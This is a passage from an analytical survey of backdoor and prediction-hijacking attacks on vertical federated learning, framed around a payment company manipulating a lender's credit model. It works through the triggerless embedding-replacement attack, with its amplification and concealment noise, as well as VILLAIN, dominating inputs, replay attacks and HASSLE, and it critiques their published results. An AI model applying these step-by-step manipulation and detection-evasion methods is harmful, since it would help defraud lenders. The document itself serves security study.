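An attacker must split a limited number of training rounds between inferring labels and planting the trigger. Naseri and colleagues tested different times for switching from the first task to the second over 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10.

| Round in which planting began | Attack success rate | Main task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 30 | 73% | 79% |
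| 60 | 85% | 77% |
| 80 | 61% | 80% |
| 90 | 37% | 81% |

An attacker who started early put the pattern on too many wrong records, while one who started late left the top model too little time to learn it. The best time to start differed between datasets, and a real attacker would have only one chance to choose it.

The attack can still work when a few labels are wrong. Xuan and colleagues found that their method sometimes mislabeled dogs as cats, with little effect on success. Wrong labels mattered less in their ten-class task than they would in lending, however, because a random picture has only about a one in ten chance of belonging to the target class. Even a group with a fair number of wrong labels therefore contains a much higher share of that class than the data as a whole. Deeper top models made gradients a less reliable guide to labels and reduced the attack's success on CIFAR-10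 and ImageNet.

Other parties also dilute the pattern. When Bai and colleagues divided the features among more participants, VILLAIN's success rate on the consumer-credit data fell from 100% with two participants to 90% with four and 66% with six. On CIFAR-10, it stayed at 99% with four but fell to 66% with eight and 24% with sixteen. Dilution was only part of the reason, because the share of records that the attacker correctly identified as belonging to the target class also fell, from 96% with two participants on CIFAR-10 to 65% with sixteen.

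Planting a trigger also leaves evidence with the lender, which can store every embedding it receives. An applicant's embedding normally changes gradually as the bottom model learns, so a sudden jump could reveal that the company had swapped it or added a pattern. Bai and colleagues worried that the lender would notice the same embedding being sent for different people during label inference, so their attacker rotates among several. Heavy poisoning can also reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In BadVFL, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81% without an attack, 77% with 10% of the data poisoned, and 70% with half poisoned. A lender might miss the smaller drop because it would not know how accurate an honestly trained model would have been.

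A planted trigger may also lose its effect. Lee and colleagues observed that the top model's response to VILLAIN's pattern gradually weakened as training continued. An attacker might have to keep poisoning records until training ends, which would add to the evidence. The triggerless attack of Liu and colleagues avoids these problems by not planting a trigger.

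## The triggerless attack step by step

In the attack that Liu and colleagues describe, the payment company trains its bottom model as agreed, so the lender ends up with the same model it would have had if every partner were honest. When the lender asks for a prediction, the company replaces the applicant's true embedding with an exaggerated version of a typical embedding of borrowers who repaid.

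### Building the false embedding

In the earlier example with eight borrowers, the class centre for "repaid" was (3, 2), the one for "defaulted" was (−1, −1), and a new applicant had the embedding (0, 1). To get this applicant approved, the company takes five steps:

1. During training, it follows the protocol and records the embeddings it sends in the last pass through the data.
2. It infers labels by clustering these embeddings and takes the centre of the class it wants, written $\bar{e}_t$. Here that is (3, 2).
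3. It multiplies the centre by the amplification factor $\eta$. With $\eta = 3.5$, the result is (10.5, 7).
4. It adds Gaussian noise $\delta$, which consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. If the draw is (0.3, −0.6), the result is (10.8, 6.4).
5. It sends (10.8, 6.4) to the lender instead of (0, 1).

Steps 3 and 4 together give the false embedding:

$$\tilde{e} = \eta\,\bar{e}_t + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

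This is full embedding replacement, because what the company sends contains nothing from the applicant's own record. VILLAIN instead adds its pattern to the applicant's true embedding, so the applicant's real data still affect what is sent.

The noise is there for concealment. If the company sent exactly (10.5, 7) for every applicant it wanted approved, the lender could notice the repetition. Liu and colleagues tried different amounts of noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They got the best results with a mean of zero and a standard deviation half as large as that of the embeddings of the labelled records. In the example, the labelled borrowers are A at (2, 1) and E at (0, −1). Each element has a standard deviation of 1 across these two, so the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.5. (With one labelled record per class, the attacker has no spread within a class to measure, so it has to use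 the spread across classes.)

More surprisingly, they also report that noise significantly raised the success rate. They suggest that it compensates for errors in the class centre. But zero-mean noise is as likely to push an embedding away from "will repay" as towards it. It helps the attack when the class centre alone would narrowly fail to get an applicant approved, and hurts it when the centre alone would narrowly succeed, so it should help mainly when the centre is poor. Too much noise, or noise with a non-zero mean, made the attack less successful.

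The attack requires little computation. On an ordinary four-core processor, it took about 28 seconds for the whole CINIC-10 test set, roughly the same as VILLAIN.

### Which records the attacker alters

The attack has two modes. The company can replace the embeddings of any records, or only those of records that seem to belong to one class, called the source class. A payment company that wanted to help bad borrowers would probably prefer the selective mode, with "defaulted" as the source class, because the lender would approve most of the other applicants anyway and every false embedding increases the risk of getting caught.

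In the selective mode, the company first runs its bottom model honestly on each new record. It then compares the true embedding with all of its class centres and picks the most similar one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathrm{sim}(\bar{e}_c,\, e^4).$$

If $\hat{y}$ is the source class, the company sends a false embedding. Otherwise it sends the true one. The paper does not specify how to measure similarity, and the choice can change $\hat{y}$. The applicant at (0, 1) is closer to the centre for "defaulted" by distance, but closer to the centre for "repaid" by the angle between the vectors, so a company using the angle would send the true embedding.

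Liu and colleagues call the any-record mode a "dirty-label" attack and the selective mode a "clean-label" attack. These terms usually refer to the labels of poisoned training records, and Bai and colleagues use them that way. The triggerless attacker poisons no training records, so the usual distinction does not apply to either mode.

In the any-record mode, the success rate is the share of altered records that the model assigns to the target class. In the selective mode, it is the same share, but only among altered records that truly belong to the source class. Source-class records that the attacker failed to recognise are left out, which makes a large difference when label inference is weak. On CIFAR-10, the selective mode had a success rate of 84%, but the attacker inferred only 21% of labels correctly. If it also recognised 21% of source-class pictures, it would change the prediction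 for only about 17% of them.

### Why the size of the embedding matters

The payment company has to outweigh three honest partners. The earlier toy system, which adds one number from each company, shows how large a number it must send. Suppose each honest company sends −1 for an applicant who is likely to default, and the payment company's class centre for "repaid" is +1.

| Amplification factor η | Honest companies | Payment company | Total | Prediction |
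|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +1 | −2 | Will default |
| 3 | −3 | +3 | 0 | Tie |
| 3.5 | −3 | +3.5 | +0.5 | Will repay |

With $n$ honest companies that each send $-h$ and a class centre of $a$, the company needs

$$\eta > \frac{n\,h}{a}.$$

If all parties carry equal weight, so that $h = a$, the factor has to exceed $n$, the ratio of honest to malicious parties, which Liu and colleagues write as $\eta_0$. In their experiment with three honest parties and one attacker, $\eta_0$ was 3. The success rate rose with $\eta$ and mostly levelled off somewhere above $\eta_0$. They recommend a factor slightly larger than $\eta_0$.

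Success rises gradually instead of jumping from zero to 100% at $\eta_0$ because the factor needed differs between applicants. If the honest companies send −1.2, −0.8 and −0.5 for one applicant, the payment company needs a factor above 2.5. If they send −1.5 each for another, it needs a factor above 4.5. The company never sees these numbers, so it cannot choose the factor to suit each applicant. A larger factor makes the attack succeed for more applicants, and the curve flattens once few are left.

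The experiments also showed that success typically dropped sharply once $\eta$ exceeded about twice $\eta_0$. Liu and colleagues give two reasons: defenses are more likely to detect a very large embedding, and such an embedding may cause a wrong answer other than the one the attacker wants. The second reason is the more useful explanation, because detection can lower the success rate only if a defense is running. An unintended wrong answer is possible only with three or more classes, so it cannot arise in the sum above, which has two possible answers.

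Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify a picture of a dog as a ship. The other parties' embeddings contribute 3 to the score for "dog", 0 to "ship" and −2 to "truck". The attacker's class centre for "ship" is contaminated with mislabelled trucks, and contributes −1 to "dog", +1 to "ship" and +1.4 to "truck".

| Amplification factor η | Dog | Ship | Truck | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
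| 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.6 | Dog |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | Ship |
| 4 | −1 | 4 | 3.6 | Ship |
| 6 | −3 | 6 | 6.4 | Truck |

The honest parties' evidence against "truck" keeps that class's score low at a moderate factor. At a very large factor, only the attacker's embedding matters, so any flaw in the class centre decides the result. With a simple top model and two classes, the payment company would not have this problem, and its only reason to keep the factor low would be to avoid detection.

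### Results

The success rates below come from the same experiments as the label inference figures given earlier. These experiments used one labelled example per class, four passive parties (three on Criteo) and no defense. Liu and colleagues divided the features among the parties at random. The active party's top model joined the embeddings and passed them through a fully connected layer.

| Dataset | Any record | Source class only |
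|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.97% | 94.47% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.06% | 81.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.08% | 83.99% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.54% | 92.72% |
| Criteo | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The any-record figures are averages, and on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 the paper gives a spread of 11 to 13 percentage points around them. An attacker has only one trained model to work with, so the attack may succeed less often than average.

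Main task accuracy was slightly higher than with any of the trigger-based attacks in the comparison. On MNIST, the model classified 96.48% of untouched test images correctly, compared with 96.37% to 96.44% for the others. The attacker does nothing wrong during training, so accuracy stays where honest training would have put it. Liu and colleagues present the higher accuracy as an advantage, though it follows from the attack's design.

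With more passive parties, the attack became less successful.

| Passive parties | MNIST | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 2 | 97.23% | 94.29% |
| 4 | 93.97% | 91.87% |
| 7 (MNIST) or 8 (CINIC-10) | 84.11% | 77.92% |
| 14 or 16 | 77.66% | 75.14% |
| 28 or 32 | 70.78% | 54.25% |

With 32 passive parties, the attack succeeds 54.25% of the time, which the abstract describes as high. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing, but the attack still fails almost half the time. The attack gets harder as parties join because the attacker has more honest embeddings to outweigh. By the rule above, it would need a factor of more than 31 with 32 parties. It also holds a smaller share of each picture, so its class centres contain less information about the class. Real projects usually have a handful of participants, so the upper rows of the table are the relevant ones for the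 lender.

The attack can work on CIFAR-10 even though the attacker inferred only about 21% of the labels correctly, if the mistakes are spread evenly across classes. Suppose 21% of the pictures in the cluster labelled "ship" are ships and each of the other nine classes makes up about 9%. The influences of the other classes then roughly cancel, and the class centre still points weakly towards "ship". Amplification strengthens this weak signal. If most of the mistakes were trucks, however, the centre would point towards "truck". The 21% is also an average over all classes, so the cluster for the target class may have been purer.

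Other experiments fit this explanation. On MNIST and CINIC-10, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker up to 450 labelled examples per class instead of one, and the attack's success improved only modestly. Varying the number of records per training batch or the length of the embeddings, from a quarter to four times the original, made little difference. Longer training helped the attack on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, because a better bottom model separates the classes more clearly.

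They also varied the source and target classes on MNIST and concluded that the attack hardly depends on them. But that experiment used a single passive party, the setting where the attack succeeds 100% of the time anyway, so it is weak evidence of how classes compare when honest parties are present.

#### Conflicting figures for CINIC-10

The paper reports three different any-record success rates for what appears to be the same experiment on CINIC-10, with four passive parties and the standard bottom model. The rate is 88.54% in the main results, 91.87% in the comparison of party numbers, and 72.35% in the experiment on additional layers, for the model without any. The comparison of party numbers does match the main results for the selective mode, at 92.72%. In the experiment on additional layers, 88.54% is the rate for the model with two.

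For CIFAR-10, the model without additional layers has the same success rate as in the main results, 85.08%, so the CINIC-10 figures should match too. Random variation between runs is large enough to explain the gap between them, but the main CINIC-10 result may also have come from a larger model, or someone may have copied a number into the wrong place. The attack works on CINIC-10 by any of these figures, but comparisons that depend on a difference of 10 or 15 points on that dataset are unreliable.

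### "2 to 50 times" better than triggers

According to the abstract, the attack outperforms three trigger-based attacks, VILLAIN, BadVFL and BackSplitVFL, by 2 to 50 times. Liu and colleagues reran all three in their own system. The figure of 50 comes from MNIST with four passive parties, where the triggerless attack succeeded 93.97% of the time and VILLAIN 1.89%. Compared with the best of the three on each dataset, the triggerless attack's success rate was about 46 times as high on MNIST, 18 times on CINIC-10, 9 times on CIFAR-10 and 7 times on Fashion-MNIST, and about the same on Criteo.

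Ratios like these depend mainly on how close the weaker attack's success rate is to zero. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time on MNIST has failed, since even a model that hasn't been attacked misclassifies about 4% of the test images. If VILLAIN had scored 1% instead of 2%, the reported ratio would have doubled without any change in the triggerless attack.

#### One passive party

With a single passive party, the advantage over the best trigger-based attack almost disappears. The triggerless attack reached 100% on all five datasets, while VILLAIN reached between 98.66% and 100%, and BadVFL between 94.93% and 100%. Only BackSplitVFL did much worse on the image datasets.

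The 100% success rate is expected. The active party has no features of its own and there is no other passive party, so the top model's only input is the attacker's embedding. If the attacker always sends the class centre for "repaid", the top model receives practically the same input for every record and gives the same answer. The attack then succeeds on every record as long as the model classifies that point as "repaid". In this setting, the lender would have to rely on a single company for everything it knows about an applicant.

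#### Criteo

On Criteo, all four attacks succeeded at least 99.9% of the time with three passive parties. The paper's other measurements suggest that this had little to do with the attacks and came mainly from the model's bias towards the target class. In the runs with triggers, the model correctly classified more than 99% of training records in the target class, but only about 78% of all test records. If it behaved similarly on both sets, nearly all of its mistakes were records of the other class that it assigned to the target class. Such a model needs very little manipulation to predict the target class. Advertising data typically contain far more ignored advertisements than clicks, so the target class may have been the one with most of the records.

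#### Four passive parties

The main gap is on the images with four passive parties. Bai and colleagues also tested VILLAIN with four participants, but got very different results.

| Dataset | Triggerless attack | VILLAIN, run by Liu and colleagues | VILLAIN, run by Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.97% | 1.89% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.08% | 7.85% | 98.57% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.54% | 0.00% | 84.98% |

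The systems differed, so the last column does not prove that VILLAIN is better. Bai and colleagues used larger bottom models on the photographs and a deeper top model. Their attacker also raised its learning rate early in training and inferred labels by swapping embeddings. With four participants, 91% of the CIFAR-10 pictures it assigned to the target class belonged there. In the later experiments, label inference was about 21% accurate for all four attacks, which suggests that Liu and colleagues gave every attack the same clustering method. If so, VILLAIN ran without one of its main components.

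The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues also suggests that an attack's success depends heavily on the set-up. On CIFAR-10, with two parties each holding half of the image, VILLAIN succeeded 9.99% of the time and BackSplitVFL 88.04%. Liu and colleagues found the reverse when one passive party held the whole image, with 99.35% for VILLAIN and 15.84% for BackSplitVFL. BackSplitVFL did worse there even though having more of the image should have made the attack easier. A comparison in one system therefore can't settle which type of attack is stronger.

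#### How much is due to amplification

Liu and colleagues give four reasons for the gap when there are several parties. First, attackers who use triggers infer labels poorly, so they put the trigger on many wrong records. Second, they plant it in training data, which may differ from the data at prediction time. Third, they keep the trigger small to avoid detection. Fourth, the honest parties dilute its effect.

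Poor label inference and differences between training and test data cannot be the main explanation on their own. Both were present with one passive party, where VILLAIN succeeded 99.35% of the time on CIFAR-10 with equally poor labels. The difference was the presence of honest parties, so dilution and the small size of the triggers are likelier causes. A larger trigger is an obvious remedy for dilution.

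For the eight borrowers in the example, VILLAIN's default setting would shift each element of an embedding by about 0.8, moving the applicant's embedding from (0, 1) to roughly (0.8, 1.8). The triggerless attack sends (10.8, 6.4), a shift about 14 times as large in the first dimension and 7 times as large in the second. Bai and colleagues found that VILLAIN succeeded more often with a larger pattern, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10, but the largest they tried was two and a half times the default.

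A fair test would let both kinds of attack change the embedding by the same amount. One could enlarge the triggers until they matched the triggerless attack, or run the triggerless attack with $\eta = 1$. Liu and colleagues varied the factor for their own attack but do not report doing the same for the triggers. BackSplitVFL comes closest to a direct comparison, since it also computes its pattern from the centre of similar embeddings and scales it up, but they do not report the size of the pattern they used for it. Their results therefore do not show how much of the advantage comes from doing without a trigger and how much from sending a far larger vector.

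There are also signs that the model never learned the triggers in the four-party experiments. On MNIST, it correctly classified more than 99% of the training records that had the trigger and truly belonged to the target class, which Liu and colleagues take as confirmation that the attackers had implanted the backdoor. But the model also correctly classified about 98% of all target-class records, most of which had no trigger, so the honest parties' embeddings were enough. A better check would be to add the trigger to training records of other classes and see whether the prediction changes. The 2% success rate on test data suggests that it would not have.

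### Variants that abandon honest training

The attack depends on how much the company's embedding influences the top model, and the company can increase that influence during training. Liu and colleagues tested two ways to do this. In both, the company is no longer honest-but-curious, so it can no longer claim that an audit of the training would find nothing wrong.

One way to strengthen the attack is to add fully connected layers to the bottom model. When all passive parties did so, the any-record success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.08% with no added layers to 92.34% with one and 98.54% with three. When only the attacker did so, one layer raised it to 99.66%. On CINIC-10, one layer raised the rate from 72.35% to 80.38% when all passive parties added it, and to 97.68% when only the attacker did. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to embeddings that represent the labels better.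 The larger effect when the attacker acts alone suggests that the top model also learns to rely more on the party with the best embeddings. Adding layers breaks the rules if the parties agreed on the design of every bottom model, as they normally would before training.

The other way is to train with a higher learning rate than the other parties, as VILLAIN does. The table shows the success rates when the honest parties used a learning rate of 0.01 and all parties trained for ten passes through the data.

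| Attacker's learning rate | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.61% | 88.62% | 50.55% | 47.86% |
| 0.1 | 94.79% | 95.31% | 78.26% | 86.07% |
| 1 | 98.08% | 98.12% | 97.96% | 99.77% |

The first row shows the honest version of the attack, in which the attacker behaved exactly as agreed. It succeeded only about half the time on the two sets of photographs. The much higher figures in the main results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 reappear in an experiment in which every party used a learning rate of 1, so the main experiments presumably used that rate too. This is higher than in the other attack papers for which Zhao and colleagues list a rate, which used between 0.001 and 0.1. After ten passes at a rate of 0.01, the models were probably not fully trained, and longer training might have closed part of the gap. But the result shows that an honest-but-curious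 attacker cannot count on 85%, because it does not choose the conditions under which everyone trains.

The attack succeeds far less often when the attacker learns more slowly than the honest parties. When the honest parties used a learning rate of 1 and the attacker used 0.01, the success rate fell to 2.96% on MNIST and 2.51% on CIFAR-10. Presumably the top model had learned to predict without the attacker's embedding, so substituting a false one made little difference.

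### Limits of the attack and of the evidence

Besides the dependence on label inference, Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The attack needs a bottom model that separates the classes, which the attacker may not have if its features are the least informative. With many passive parties, the honest embeddings also dilute the false one, and amplifying it to compensate makes it easier to detect.

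They play down the problem of uninformative features, arguing that partners in a real project usually hold features of comparable importance, to balance costs and benefits. The Chinese credit scorecard is a counterexample, since the bank supplied twice as many of its variables as the payment company. A lender might well pay a minor partner less and still want its data. The attack also needs a strong link between embeddings and labels, which Liu and colleagues called an "intuitive assumption" a month later.

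The amplification rule treats all parties as equally influential, so a company can calculate $\eta_0$ from the number of partners. If the lender's model relies mostly on the bank's data, the payment company needs a larger factor than the rule gives. It cannot calculate that factor from its own embeddings, but it could try different values and watch which applicants the lender approves.

Liu and colleagues released the paper on 24 February 2026, and no revised version or independent replication seems to have appeared since. All the success rates for the triggerless attack therefore come from their own implementation. Four of the five datasets are image datasets that they split among simulated companies. On the fifth, Criteo, every attack they tried succeeded.

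## Earlier and related ways for one party to control a prediction

Liu and colleagues claim to be the first to observe that triggers are not essential in VFL. However, two groups had shown in 2022 that one dishonest party could steer an honestly trained model towards a chosen class. A third group later used the lender's gradients to build an embedding for the same purpose, but this required interfering with training. These attacks differ from the 2026 attack mainly in what the attacker has to see, and they help show which parts of it are new.

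### Inputs that drown out the other parties

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) described the earliest of the three, the adversarial dominating input, in *ADI*, which they first posted in January of that year. It is a set of feature values that makes the prediction nearly independent of what the other parties submit. A dominating input should work with almost any applicant's bank data, whereas an ordinary adversarial example gets one applicant misclassified and usually fails when the attacker pairs it with another applicant's data.

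The attacker might want money as well as a particular prediction. Some VFL projects pay each participant according to how much its data contributed to a prediction. If the payment company's input alone determines the prediction, the bank's data appears to contribute nothing, and the payment company collects most of the reward.

Let $f$ be the score that the whole system gives to the class the attacker wants, and let $x^4_*$ be the payment company's altered features. The formal definition requires the variance of the score to stay below a small number $\epsilon$ as the other companies' features vary over their normal range:

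$$\mathrm{Var}_{x^1,x^2,x^3}\big[f(x^1, x^2, x^3, x^4_*)\big] \le \epsilon.$$

Such inputs exist in a logistic regression because it adds up the parties' contributions and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the honest companies' contributions total between −3 and +3, depending on the applicant. If the payment company contributes +0.5, the probability of repayment ranges from about 0.08 to 0.97. If it contributes +10, the probability is at least 0.999 for any applicant. Pang and colleagues prove that dominating inputs exist for both logistic regression and neural networks in VFL.

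A complete view of the other parties' data is hard to get, so Pang and colleagues used a more practical test in their experiments. They counted an input as dominating if the model predicted the target class for at least 95% of the other parties' test records, or 99% under a stricter threshold. Unlike the variance definition, this test excludes an input that always leads to a refusal when the attacker wants an approval.

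#### The search

To find a dominating input, the attacker needs some idea of what the other parties' data look like. Pang and colleagues suggest that it could conspire with a few customers, who give the other companies normal-looking data and tell the attacker what they submitted. On MNIST, 20 images were enough. The attack also worked when the attacker knew only the range of the other party's values. The search proceeds as follows:

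1. The attacker starts from one of its own inputs and pairs it with a conspirator's record.
2. It looks for a small change to its input that makes the target class more likely and also makes the output less sensitive to the other parties' data.
3. It adds the change to its input and moves on to the next conspirator's record.
4. It stops when the input dominates enough records, or after a set number of rounds.

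The attacker has no access to the other models, so it cannot calculate the gradients for the second step. It estimates them by making tiny changes and comparing the outputs. A stealthier version of the search keeps each feature within its normal variation, but fewer inputs then become dominating.

Pang and colleagues argue that this does not require constant access to the system, because the attacker prepares the conspirators' records in advance. That seems optimistic, since the attacker needs a new joint prediction each time it changes its own input to see the effect. In their set-up, a coordinator returns the results to all parties, whereas in the lender's system only the lender sees them.

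#### Universal perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors when added to many different images. Because dominating inputs sound similar, Pang and colleagues compared the two on MNIST. The perturbations fooled the model about 90% of the time, but when the attacker applied them to its own inputs, none of those inputs dominated at the 95% threshold and only 0.21% did at a 90% threshold. With the search method Pang and colleagues developed, over 33.9% of inputs dominated at 95%.

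The 33.9% is the share of the attacker's inputs that would each produce the attacker's chosen class for at least 95% of the other party's records, so it is not comparable with an attack success rate. An attacker who needs only one such input can discard the rest, which makes the attack stronger than the figure suggests. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to universal perturbations, because most methods for making them aim for any wrong answer and allow changes to the whole image.

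### Replaying and generating embeddings

In December 2022, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues first posted *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, which describes an attack closer to the 2026 one. Their attacker replaces its embedding outright, and they suggest that one motive could be to sell a service that changes the results of people's loan applications.

The simplest version is the replay attack. After honest training, the payment company finds past borrowers to whom the model gave a very high probability of repayment, for example above 0.9, and stores its features or embeddings for them. When a likely defaulter applies, the company sends a stored embedding instead of the applicant's own. Because the stored embedding comes from a real person, an authenticity check might not catch the substitution.

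A real borrower's embedding may not be the most persuasive one possible, so the generation attack builds a better one. It starts from a vector of zeros and tries to shrink the gap between the target class $t$ and its strongest rival. If $p_c(v)$ is the probability of class $c$ when the attacker sends $v$, the gap is

$$\ell(v) = \max_{c \neq t} p_c(v) - p_t(v).$$

The attacker estimates the slope one element at a time. It raises element $j$ by a small amount $h$, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

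$$g_j \approx \frac{\ell(v + h\,d_j) - \ell(v - h\,d_j)}{2h},$$

where $d_j$ is 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. With $h = 0.01$, suppose the gap is 0.398 after raising the element and 0.402 after lowering it. The slope is then −0.2, so the attacker raises the element. It repeats this for randomly chosen elements and for several records that the model confidently assigns to the source class, such as "will default". The finished embedding should work for other applicants in that class, which is important because a lender may allow only one application in a given period.

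Both attacks need the model's output probabilities. Qiu and colleagues argue that a passive party may receive them because it uses the predictions in its own business or because its payment depends on them. That could be true of some partnerships, but the generation attack also needs 600 predictions by default, each made with a slightly different embedding from the attacker. The payment company cannot request predictions from the lender, and a lender that repeatedly scored the same few people would probably wonder why.

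#### Honest training and poisoned training

Qiu and colleagues tested three levels of attacker knowledge, mostly with two parties. When training was honest and the attacker could see the output probabilities, the generation attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time on two-class tasks using data about company bankruptcies, advertising clicks and film reviews, provided the attacker held more than 30% of the features. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker needed over half the features for a considerable success rate. The replay attack generally required over half the features.

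The abstract's success rate of close to 90% with only 10% of the features comes from a version of the attack that also poisons training. The attacker knows 1% of the target-class records and, from the middle of training on, adds the same random noise vector to its embeddings for them. This makes the top model more responsive to the attacker's embedding, and the generation attack then starts its search from the noise vector instead of zero. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker held half of each picture, poisoning raised the generation attack's success rate from nearly 60% to over 90%, and the replay attack's from 30% to 47%.

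The noise vector resembles a trigger, but adding it to other records usually had little effect by itself. In a CIFAR-10 test where the attacker held 30% of the features, this succeeded almost 0% of the time after poisoning 1% of the target class, and just over 10% after poisoning 9%. On the advertising and film-review data, the vector worked alone once the attacker held more than half the features. The poisoned version therefore mixes the two kinds of attack, and we cannot tell from its results what an attacker could achieve after honest training.

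In the third version, the attacker does not see the output probabilities. It knows the labels of 1% of the records from all classes (500 pictures on CIFAR-10) and trains a surrogate, a small substitute for the top model that uses only the attacker's embeddings. It then optimises a false embedding against the surrogate. This attacker also poisons training. The results were worse than with real output probabilities, but the attack still worked if the attacker held more than half the features, or more than 30% in two-class tasks.

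#### Which parties and classes are vulnerable

Qiu and colleagues found that adding parties did not weaken their attacks and sometimes strengthened them, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it weakened the triggerless attack. The difference may come from how they divided the features. In Liu's 2026 experiments, each added party reduced the attacker's share. In Qiu's 2022 experiments, the attacker always held 10%, and each added party took another 10% from the party with the labels. That party held 90% of the features when there were only two parties, but with ten parties, each held 10%.

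The number of partners is therefore a poor guide to how hard the attack will be. A payment company might succeed more easily against five minor partners than against one bank whose data largely determine the prediction. This is another reason to doubt the rule that bases the amplification factor only on the number of honest parties.

The choice of classes also made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, with 30% of the features, the generation attack changed the prediction from horse to deer 87.23% of the time, but from horse to car only 0.01% of the time. It generally worked best when both classes were animals or both were vehicles. Liu and colleagues saw little such variation in the triggerless attack, but they might have found more if they had varied the classes with honest parties present.

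### HASSLE

*HASSLE* (He and Chang, July 2025) starts from the observation that the gradients the lender returns during training help the attacker. When the payment company sends an embedding for a borrower who repaid, the returned gradient shows how to change that embedding to make "will repay" more likely. With enough of these gradients, the company can build an embedding that pushes the lender's model toward that prediction, without seeing any output probabilities.

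The attacker needs to know the number of classes and one record from the target class. It then takes four steps:

1. Before joint training begins, it trains its bottom model on its own unlabelled data, a technique known as self-supervised learning. Its embeddings are then more informative than the other parties' from the start, and the top model learns to rely on them.
2. From the second pass through the data onwards, it compares the direction of the known record's gradient with the directions of all the others, and averages the similarity over several passes. It selects the records that match best. On CIFAR-10 it takes 1,250 pictures, a quarter of the estimated class size.
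3. It sends a single adversarial embedding $h$ in place of its real embeddings for the selected records. After each batch it subtracts the average of the gradients it gets back for $h$, then scales the result to the average length of an ordinary embedding.
4. It continues until training ends, and sends the final version of $h$ whenever it wants the target class.

The attack interferes with training in the third step. The top model repeatedly receives $h$ for records with the target label, so it learns to associate $h$ with that label, much as it would learn a trigger. He and Chang acknowledge that their attack depends mainly on this effect. The gradients come from records that actually belong to the target class, where the other parties' embeddings usually support the attacker's. At prediction time the attacker has to overcome embeddings that point to another class, which it never does during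 training.

On CIFAR-10, with a three-layer top model, every record that the attacker's label inference selected belonged to the target class. VILLAIN's embedding-swapping test was right only 15.4% of the time in the same system, although the VILLAIN paper reported 96% with two participants. He and Chang explain that swapping an embedding does not reliably change the output of a top model with several layers, so the returned gradient is a poor indicator of the label.

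#### Results with two, three and four parties

When comparing attacks, He and Chang gave every attacker that poisons training a correct list of target-class records, so that differences in label inference would not affect the results. They also included two attacks that do not interfere with training. The first, Replace, sends the embedding of one known target-class record. The second, an altered version of LR-BA (Gu and Bai, 2023), trains a surrogate on four labelled records per class and optimises an embedding against it.

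The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10. The number of parties includes the active party, which holds an equal share of each picture. The poisoning attacks began around the seventh pass through the data.

| Attack | Interferes with training | Two parties | Three parties | Four parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | No | 44.9% | 14.1% | 13.9% |
| LR-BA, altered | No | 78.4% | 30.8% | 11.3% |
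| VILLAIN | Yes | 67.1% | 24.5% | 22.7% |
| BadVFL* | Yes | 78.4% | 44.2% | 34.3% |
| HASSLE without the first step | Yes | 81.8% | 58.8% | 52.1% |
| HASSLE | Yes | 99.8% | 79.4% | 52.9% |

With two parties, HASSLE also succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and more than 99% of the time on the other three datasets. With four parties, its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell by almost half, and the self-supervised training made hardly any difference. He and Chang suggest that a narrow strip of a small picture contains too little for the bottom model to learn from. On the larger pictures of ImageNette, HASSLE still succeeded 91.6% of the time with four parties.

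On ImageNette, HASSLE's success rate fell below 50% when the attacker held less than 30% of each picture and one other party held the rest. HASSLE nearly always succeeded when four parties held equal shares, even though the attacker's share was still below 30%. This fits the finding of Qiu and colleagues that the attacker's success depends on how the rest of the features are divided.

The self-supervised training could also help a triggerless attacker. It happens before the parties exchange anything, and it benefits the lender. With two parties, main task accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.1% to 83.2%. Unless the parties had agreed on how to initialise their bottom models, the payment company could do this training openly and present it as good work.

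#### Replacement without amplification

Liu and colleagues did not report results for their attack with an amplification factor of 1, and Replace is the nearest available substitute. With four parties on CIFAR-10, sending an ordinary target-class embedding failed about six times in seven. The triggerless attack succeeded 85.08% of the time against the same number of honest parties. This suggests that much of its success comes from amplification, though the two systems also differed in other ways. He and Chang used a deeper top model and embeddings of only 10 numbers, compared with 1,024 for Liu and colleagues. Replace also copies one record, which may be less typical of its class than a class centre.

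The Income dataset, which is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, is closer to lending. With two parties, Replace succeeded 6.1% of the time and the altered LR-BA 5.6%, while HASSLE reached 100%. The attackers targeted the high-income class, which is rarer. A company that wanted a loan approved would normally target the common class, which should be easier.

### Who showed it first

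The attacks require different things of the attacker, even where the false embedding does the same job.

| Attack | Conduct in training | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial dominating inputs | Honest | Prediction scores, and some of the other parties' records or the range of their values |
| Replay and generation, basic version | Honest | Output probabilities |
| Generation with a surrogate | Poisons some records | Labels for 1% of the records |
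| HASSLE | Poisons some records | One record from the target class |
| Triggerless attack (2026) | Honest | One labelled record from every class |

Four years before the triggerless paper, Pang and colleagues showed that an attacker can force a chosen class after honest training, without planting anything. Liu and colleagues cite this work but wrongly describe it as an untargeted attack. The attack's search takes a target class as an input, and the 95% test counts only predictions of that class.

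Omitting the replay attack is more serious because that attack is the closer precedent. The attacker trains honestly, then at prediction time replaces its embedding with one typical of the target class. Liu and colleagues cite two other papers by Qiu but not the replay attack paper, and they do not cite HASSLE either. Qiu and colleagues also call their own work the first to explore how one party can manipulate predictions by replacing its features, although dominating inputs had appeared eleven months earlier.

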